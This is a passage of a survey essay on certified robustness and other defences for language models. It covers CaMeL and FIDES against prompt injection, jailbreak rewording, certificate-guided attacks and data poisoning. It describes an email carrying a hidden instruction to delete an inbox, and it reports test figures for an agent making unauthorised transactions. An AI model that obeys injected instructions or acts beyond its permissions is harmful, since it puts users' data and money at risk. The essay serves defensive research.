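Chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still generating it. OpenAI's system can do this because it pauses the text only when a classifier flags a problem. A vote on complete replies would delay every answer until the model had finished enough replies and a judge had labelled them.

The system could vote on each part of the reply as it appears, but the correct label can change as the text grows. A general introduction to a chemical may be harmless until the next paragraph explains how to make a weapon from it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* trains its probes so that they can label an opening harmless even if the text later becomes harmful. A certificate for the opening wouldn't cover the rest, so the system would need a new one at each stage. With ten stages and 100 copies per stage, one reply would take 1,000 runs.

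In a conversation, the model's input includes all earlier messages and replies. If an attacker changes one word of the first message, the chatbot may word its whole first reply differently. That reply is part of the input for the second message, so one edit by the attacker can change dozens of words that the model reads. A certificate that covers six edits to the conversation may therefore fail to cover one edit to the first message.

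One solution would be to treat the whole conversation as the classifier's computation and rerun it from the start for every copy. But the user wrote the later messages in response to the original replies, and a rerun may produce different ones. If the chatbot originally asked "Which model of car?" but asks "What year is it?" in a rerun, the user's answer no longer fits.

Sampling errors also accumulate. If a service issued a million certificates at 99.9% confidence, up to about 1,000 would be incorrect on average. Raising the confidence would reduce that number but require more copies or smaller radii.

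### Rules enforced outside the model

Prompt injections can do harm because agents act on what they read. One way to limit the harm is to build the surrounding software so that a model fooled by hidden instructions can't take certain actions.

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, from 2025, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues do this with a system called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a builder's invoice in an inbox and forward it to an accountant. CaMeL handles the request in three steps:

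1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program. It searches the inbox, picks out the invoice, looks up the accountant's address and sends the email.
2. A second language model, which can't use any tools, reads the emails and returns the details the program needs, such as which attachment is the invoice.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks these records against security rules before it sends anything.

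A hidden instruction in one of the emails to delete the inbox can't add that step to the program, because the program is already written when the second model reads the email. The hidden text could still trick the second model into picking the wrong attachment, such as a bank statement. The security rules can then block the outgoing email if the accountant isn't allowed to see that document.

This guarantee holds for any text an attacker might put in the emails, however long, so it has no radius. It doesn't depend on how well either model resists manipulation, and it needs no sampling. But it covers only what the system does, and doesn't certify that the models' output stays the same.

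Hidden text can still make the second model report the wrong price when the user asks for a summary of the builder's emails, and no rule about sending data would catch the error. Someone also has to write the rules. Loose rules allow harmful actions, while strict ones may require so many approvals that users start clicking "yes" without reading. The design also works only if the user's request is trustworthy, so it does not protect against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

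CaMeL also makes agents somewhat less useful. An agent using it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, compared with 84% without it. Some requests fit the design badly. If a user writes "Do whatever my manager's last email asks", the first model can't plan the steps without reading the email, but reading it would give the sender control over the program.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system designed to let the agent plan as it goes. FIDES labels every piece of data by whether its source is trusted and who may read it. When the planning model reads untrusted text, its later decisions also count as untrusted, and the system can block risky actions based on them. To keep this from happening too often, FIDES can store untrusted text under a name that the planning model can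 pass to a tool without reading the contents. It can also ask an isolated model a narrow question about the text, such as whether an email mentions a deadline, and restrict the answer to yes or no. As with CaMeL, the strength of the guarantee depends on the quality of the labels and rules.

The system cards for Astra and Opus 5 describe defences against prompt injection that rely more on trained models. OpenAI uses adversarial training, and Anthropic uses probes on the material an agent reads. Some Anthropic products also have a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. This classifier serves much the same purpose as CaMeL's rule check, but an attacker may be able to fool it.

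OpenAI also instructs its agents when to ask for the user's approval, but the model can fail to follow these instructions. In tests with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions, Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8% without the instructions and 4.3% with them. Software that enforced the same rule would have held those transactions until the user approved them.

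## What the dispute over research value turns on

No company is publicly known to protect a chatbot with certificates. One could therefore object to the whole line of research on the grounds that certificates don't matter for language, since the people who run these systems manage without them. This argument may well appear in peer reviews or online discussions, but the published critics of certification give other reasons. Li lists "questions on research value" among the obstacles to trustworthy language models, but doesn't make this argument. Mangal and colleagues come closest when they ask whether, given how few practitioners adopt certified defences, the problem might be "of limited practical relevance and not worthy of the resources invested". They then argue that the research is worthwhile.

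### The missing premise

Written out in full, the objection has three steps:

1. Companies that run chatbots don't use certificates.
2. If companies don't use a safety technique, research on it has little value.
3. Research on certificates for language therefore has little value.

The short version leaves out step 2, which is false as a general rule. Adversarial training is a counterexample. Mangal and colleagues trace it to a 2015 paper on image classifiers, years before the first modern chatbots. Anyone who judged it then by its use in chatbots would have called it worthless. OpenAI now uses it to train GPT-6 Astra to resist jailbreaks.

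Practical use can also make a technique look better than it is. Companies sell filters called guardrails to protect language models from malicious prompts. Schulhoff explains in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that sellers usually test a guardrail on a fixed set of prompts written to attack other models, which hides how easily adaptive attacks break it.

A weaker version of the objection is still reasonable. Researchers first certified text classifiers in 2019, and the lack of visible adoption in the seven years since is some evidence that certificates have little practical value. The strength of that evidence depends on why developers don't use them.

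### Why developers might do without certificates

The amount of computation required is an obvious explanation for a chatbot, which would have to vote on whole replies. It is a weaker explanation for a small filter, for which developers probably have enough computing power. Seferis and colleagues report that smoothing can use two to three orders of magnitude fewer samples with little loss. That would reduce the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used for images to between 100 and 1,000.

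Certification may also go unused because the methods aren't ready. Mangal and colleagues distinguish between certifying a model on test data before release and certifying each answer while the system is running. They consider smoothing and most forms of bound propagation too slow for live use, and recommend Lipschitz bounds instead. But Lipschitz bounds don't fit the standard attention used in language models, and the methods that do fit are too slow by their standard. Several published certificates for text also contain errors, which would put off a careful developer. If immaturity is the main reason for non-use, the lack of use supports further research rather than counting against it.

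Developers may instead understand certificates but reject the threat model, which would support the objection. A guarantee against three edits has little appeal to a company whose attackers rewrite the whole prompt. In that case, reducing the computation that certificates require and proving larger radii would change little until the radii were large enough to cover the attacks people actually use.

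Research on certified robustness would also be less valuable if there were little need for protection. If a classifier that sorts film reviews makes a mistake, the owner loses very little, and preventing that may not be worth a few points of accuracy. But the developers of the leading chatbots do need better protection, because their own tests still find successful attacks.

Few developers use certificates for image classifiers either, so the obstacles peculiar to text can't be the whole explanation, and removing them probably wouldn't lead to adoption by itself. One likely reason is that training for certification lowers accuracy. The low use of certificates for images is better evidence for the objection than their low use in chatbots, because the methods for images have had longer to mature.

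Malware detection would be an even better test, since attackers have strong reasons to evade detectors and random deletion reduced detection accuracy only slightly. If antivirus makers had tried certified detectors and dropped them, that would be much stronger evidence than a chatbot's system card.

### Proofs and the cycle of attack and defence

Mangal and colleagues mainly argue that certificates offer a way out of the cycle of attack and defence. The record of empirical defences is poor. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that adaptive attacks have broken more than 50 defences published at leading conferences. In slides on why machine learning isn't robust, Carlini (2021), a researcher known for breaking defences, listed adversarial training and certified defences under the heading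 "Not everything is broken".

The cycle may work less well for language models. Schwinn and colleagues expect fewer outsiders to test published defences, because large models are expensive to run and current attack programs are inefficient. A flaw could then go undetected because nobody had the resources to break the defence. Checking a proof doesn't require those resources. For example, a few lines of arithmetic reveal the error in Cheng and colleagues' refusal certificate.

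Certificates are also useful for measurement, because certificates and attacks bound a model's true robustness from opposite sides. For language models, the bound from attacks is unreliable because people still find better jailbreaks than automated attacks do, according to Schwinn and colleagues. A good bound from certificates would therefore be especially valuable, even for a model deployed without them. But the gap between the two bounds is already wide for small models, and Schwinn and colleagues expect the size of language models and the complexity of text to widen it. They conclude that researchers should put more effort into reliable attacks.

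Cullen and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that research on certification is poorly aligned with the security of real systems and may even weaken that security. One danger is that a user who reads that a model is "certifiably robust" may believe it resists attacks in general, when the proof covers only a small set of changes.

Another danger is that certificates can guide an attack. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built such an attack on image classifiers. It first takes steps just large enough to leave the certified region around each image it tries, since no adversarial example can lie inside. Once it finds an adversarial example, it uses the certificate around that image to move back towards the original while keeping the wrong label. It found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks did. The paper recommends keeping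 certificates confidential, which is hard to reconcile with the case for proofs, because outsiders can't check a confidential certificate.

A certificate also gives false assurance when it is wrong. *CertMoE* (2026) tested RanMASK and SelfDenoise on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, attacks often broke more than 30% of the certificates these methods issued. The paper's own method adds conditions on how the model routes tokens. It issues fewer certificates, but they held up better in tests.

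These results need explaining, because a valid smoothing proof holds for any classifier. Either many of the certificates were invalid, or the tests attacked something other than the smoothed system the certificates covered. RanMASK's published bound is a likely source of invalid certificates, since it replaces a worst case with an average. If that is the cause, the results count against that bound but not against certification in general, though a developer who trusted the certificates would still have been misled.

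### A spam filter certified to three edits

Mangal and colleagues prove that an input with a certificate is not an adversarial example, while Cullen and colleagues point out that adversarial examples can also receive certificates. Both can be right, as the example of a spam filter shows.

Suppose a spam filter labels an incoming email harmless and certifies that up to three word edits would not change the label. The filter has no record of the original email if a spammer altered it. If the spammer made at most three edits, undoing them also takes at most three, so the certificate covers the original. The filter would have labelled the original harmless too, so the edits gained the spammer nothing. If the spammer made eight edits, the certificate may not cover the original, and the filter might have labelled the original as spam.

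| What happened before the email arrived | Label the original would get | Could the edits have changed the label? |
|---|---|---|
| nobody altered it | harmless | there were none |
| a spammer made two edits | harmless | no |
| a spammer made eight edits | harmless or spam | yes |

The filter's output is the same in all three cases, so the certificate can't show whether anyone tampered with the email. It also can't show whether the label is right. A filter that has never learned to recognise a certain kind of fraud may label such an email harmless and certify that label to a large radius.

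The apparent contradiction comes from different definitions of "adversarial example". Mangal and colleagues count only altered inputs within the certified distance of the original, while Cullen and colleagues also count those further away. The remaining disagreement is about how many edits spammers make, which no theorem can settle.

The argument also depends on being able to undo the attack within the same limit. This is possible when the limit is an edit distance, which is the same in both directions. But a list of permitted synonyms may let an attacker replace "good" with "decent" without allowing the reverse, and then a certificate for the altered text may not cover the original.

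Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that if a filter withholds its verdict when it can't certify one, attackers can exploit that check to make the system less useful. Someone could send thousands of emails that narrowly fail the check and overwhelm the staff who review them. The check would also reject many ordinary texts. Judging by CERT-ED's median radii with 90% of the words deleted, a three-edit check would pass at least half of the spam-detection emails but reject at least half of the film reviews.

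### Do real attackers stay within small edits?

According to Mangal and colleagues, critics say the usual threat model for images is too weak because real attackers can do more than shift each pixel slightly. The critics also call it too strong because it assumes that attackers control every pixel, while someone who puts a sticker on a road sign controls only some of them.

For text, the assumption of complete control is often realistic, since spammers write their own emails and jailbreakers write their own prompts. But an attacker who writes the whole text has no reason to stay close to any particular version of it. Small edits are a realistic limit only when the attacker can't change the rest of the text or has a reason to keep it. For example, a malicious program has to keep working after it is changed, and a swindler may want to keep most of the wording of a script that people fall for.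 Other attackers may be able to edit only one line of a shared document. Even in the malware experiments, though, most published attacks made far more changes than the certificates covered.

Even a short jailbreak can change more words than a certificate covers. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which putting a harmful request into the past tense, or phrasing it politely, got past most leading models of the time. Changing "How do I steal a car?" to "How did people steal cars?" takes only four word edits, but they affect most of the sentence. The certificates that Chen and colleagues computed for harmful requests covered about two tokens on average. People found these weaknesses after automated attacks had missed them, which Schwinn and colleagues consider a serious argument against their own preference for simplified problems.

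Certificates may also be useful where there is no attacker. Ordinary users make typing errors and phrase the same request differently, and most of these changes are small. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies models against such variation. Its guarantee is weaker than those described so far because it allows a set share of the variants to fail, which was 10% in one test. Unmodified models could be certified only on some tasks and to a limited extent, but a correction the paper calls debiasing substantially raised the share of certified prompts. On the tested variants of certified prompts, the models' accuracy was close to 100%. This type of guarantee wouldn't stop an attacker, who would look for the variants that fail, but it could help a company that wants consistent answers for its customers.

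### Is small-edit robustness a necessary step?

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini says that changing the pixels in a picture of a cat so that a classifier mistakes it for guacamole is "not a real threat". The example matters because it shows that an attacker can easily make machine-learning models perform very badly, including in settings where the consequences are serious.

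Mangal and colleagues make a related point with a classifier that labels a cat as a dog because it has learned to rely on an irrelevant detail, a tennis ball in the picture. They regard every adversarial example as a sign of the same fault, since a meaningless change has altered the answer. A review classifier that changes its label when "film" becomes "films" has this fault whether or not anyone attacks it. They doubt that making models larger will be enough to remove the fault, because attackers search for inputs that rarely appear in ordinary training data.

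Robustness to small, harmless edits is logically necessary for robustness to every harmless rewording, because such edits are a kind of harmless rewording. It is necessary in practice only if researchers have to achieve it first. The logical point doesn't establish the practical one, because methods that work for small edits may be useless for rewordings in general.

Rando and colleagues are pessimistic about the large problem, arguing that language models have made adversarial machine learning harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work may produce little real progress. They see little hope of principled defences, because nobody can formally define the harm or set a meaningful limit on the attacks. They say existing defences train on known attacks, train against disturbances inside the model, add separate classifiers or randomly alter the input, and that none of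 these gives a calculable level of security. This is slightly overstated, because erase-and-check has a calculable guarantee, although only for requests that remain word for word in the prompt.

Yet in the same paper, Rando and colleagues recommend small, precisely defined problems for research that aims at scientific understanding, because researchers can compare methods and measure progress on them. They add that if researchers can't make progress on these problems, they have little hope of solving broader ones. Their examples of such toy problems include jailbreaks restricted to a prefix of fixed length or to a bounded change in a sentence, which they note researchers have mostly avoided. For work on practical security, they say that demonstrating a harmful attack can be worthwhile even if "harmful" has no precise definition. By this standard, the fact that certificates aren't used in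 practice is a fair objection to a paper that claims to make chatbots secure, but not to one that aims at understanding.

Schwinn and colleagues reach a similar position by asking what researchers can measure. They suggest studying one kind of harm at a time, such as whether a model can be made to use slurs, because slurs are much easier to detect than harm in general. They also suggest training a model to keep a key secret unless the user enters a hidden phrase, then measuring how well attack programs can extract the key. Neither proposal requires a certificate, but both would make certificates more meaningful. A proof that a reply contains no word from a given list, for example, wouldn't depend on another language model's judgement, because that property is exact.

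They also present the arguments against working on simplified problems. Image classifiers that withstood small pixel changes failed when researchers altered the colours or added realistic weather, so progress on a simplified problem may create a false sense of security. A company's protection also depends on filters and account monitoring, which a study of one model leaves out. And models improve so quickly that a solution to today's simplified problem may soon be obsolete.

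CaMeL shows that protecting a system doesn't always require a robust model. But Mangal and colleagues cite some evidence that robustness helps the wider system. In studies of machines that steer by camera, more accurate vision models allowed stronger safety proofs for the whole machine, and models trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on the inputs where they were locally robust. This is a correlation from another field, so it is only weak evidence of similar benefits for systems built on language models.

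### Do the methods transfer?

Li is optimistic that they do, and says the approach developed for pixel changes also works for synonyms, adversarial prompts, poisoned training data and other threats. The earlier success of random deletion partly supports this, because the method uses the same kind of voting argument as Gaussian noise.

The evidence is more mixed for data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with a model's training examples instead of its input. A known defence for classifiers divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote, so one poisoned example can affect only one model. If 70 of 100 models vote for a label and the other 30 for its rival, 19 poisoned examples can at most reduce the lead to 51 against 49, and the label still wins.

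*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) found this guarantee inadequate for chatbots. A chatbot writes one token at a time, and each token affects everything that follows. The guarantee also requires each token to stay the same. If the original answer began with "You", any other first word would count as a failure, even in a good answer. The paper keeps the separate models and the voting argument but instead certifies that an attacker can't force particular harmful output.

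Mangal and colleagues argue that accuracy and certified robustness needn't conflict. They cite a proof that an accurate classifier with exact Lipschitz certificates always exists if inputs with different correct labels lie at least twice the certified radius apart. Pictures of cats and dogs easily meet this condition for tiny pixel changes, but only some texts meet it for word changes. "The film was good" and "the film was bad" are one word apart, so no classifier can label both correctly and certify either against all one-word changes. Spam and ordinary email usually differ by many words. This may be why random deletion reduced accuracy more on film reviews than on spam.

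In the bounded-edit problem, the attitude of a response must stay the same when a set percentage of the prompt's tokens is changed. Li intends this as a counterpart of the pixel problem. Li wants a problem that isn't trivial, has a clear practical meaning, leads to methods with wider uses, and concerns the model rather than the system around it. Work on such a problem would resolve the doubts about research value only if solving it made models safer in other ways.

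The percentage makes the task demanding. Suppose a certifier used random deletion on tokens and every copy got the same label. To cover a share ε of n tokens, the deletion rate p must satisfy

p^(εn) ≥ 1/2.

For long prompts, each copy then keeps at most about 0.69/ε tokens on average, regardless of the prompt's length. The table gives the figures for a 1,000-token prompt.

| Share of tokens an attacker can change | Edits | Deletion rate needed | Tokens left in a copy |
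|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 93.3% | 67 |
| 2% | 20 | 96.6% | 34 |
| 5% | 50 | 98.6% | 14 |
| 10% | 100 | 99.3% | 7 |

Each copy of a 10,000-token prompt would keep almost the same number of tokens. A model might guess the topic from 14 scattered tokens, but it could hardly tell what the user wants. Smoothing alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem at 5%. Li suggests combining votes with attention redesigned to have a bounded Lipschitz constant, which would mean building new models instead of certifying existing ones.

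The proposal also needs to specify which changes in the model's response count as failures. Fifty tokens are enough to insert a complete harmful request into a harmless prompt, and the model should then refuse even though it would have helped before. Requiring only that refusals stay refusals would avoid this problem. A percentage limit also allows the attacker to add almost no tokens to a short prompt. At 5%, a 20-token jailbreak suffix falls within the limit only if the original prompt has at least 400 tokens, but most requests used to test jailbreaks are a single sentence.

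### Would other research buy more safety?

Developing even a useful certificate might be a poor use of researchers' time if other work did more good. Schwinn and colleagues note that classifiers on a chatbot's input and output have had strong results in tests. Similar detectors did badly for images, where the attacker's change was too small to notice and the output was a single label. A harmful conversation, however, has a meaning that a classifier can learn to recognise. Research on certificates has barely used this advantage.

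Rando and colleagues accept that layers of safeguards protect users, but worry that outsiders can learn little from them. Companies keep parts of these systems secret and change them without notice, so researchers can't reproduce an attack or tell whether a new version is more secure. Rando and colleagues also distinguish the average case from the worst case. Newer models are harder to attack on average, but most can still produce harmful output under a determined attack. As models become more capable, a single successful attack may cause more damage, so good average robustness is less reassuring even if such attacks are rare.

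That is a reason to want guarantees, but ordinary software can provide them too. Rules enforced by software, like those in CaMeL, protect agents from hidden instructions however much an attacker edits the text. Neither such rules nor a certificate with a small radius can stop a user who can freely rewrite a harmful request. Compared with the alternatives, certificates are most useful for filters that sort long texts into a few classes and face attackers who can change only a little of the text.

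Whether certification research is worth doing also depends on who does it. Schwinn and colleagues argue that universities can't compete with companies in securing the largest models, and should test basic ideas on small, open ones. They point out that even models with seven billion parameters remain hard to make robust. Academic work on certificates may therefore not take effort away from new safeguards for chatbots. At a company with a fixed safety budget, the same work would compete with better classifiers, faster fixes for jailbreaks and stricter controls on what agents can do.
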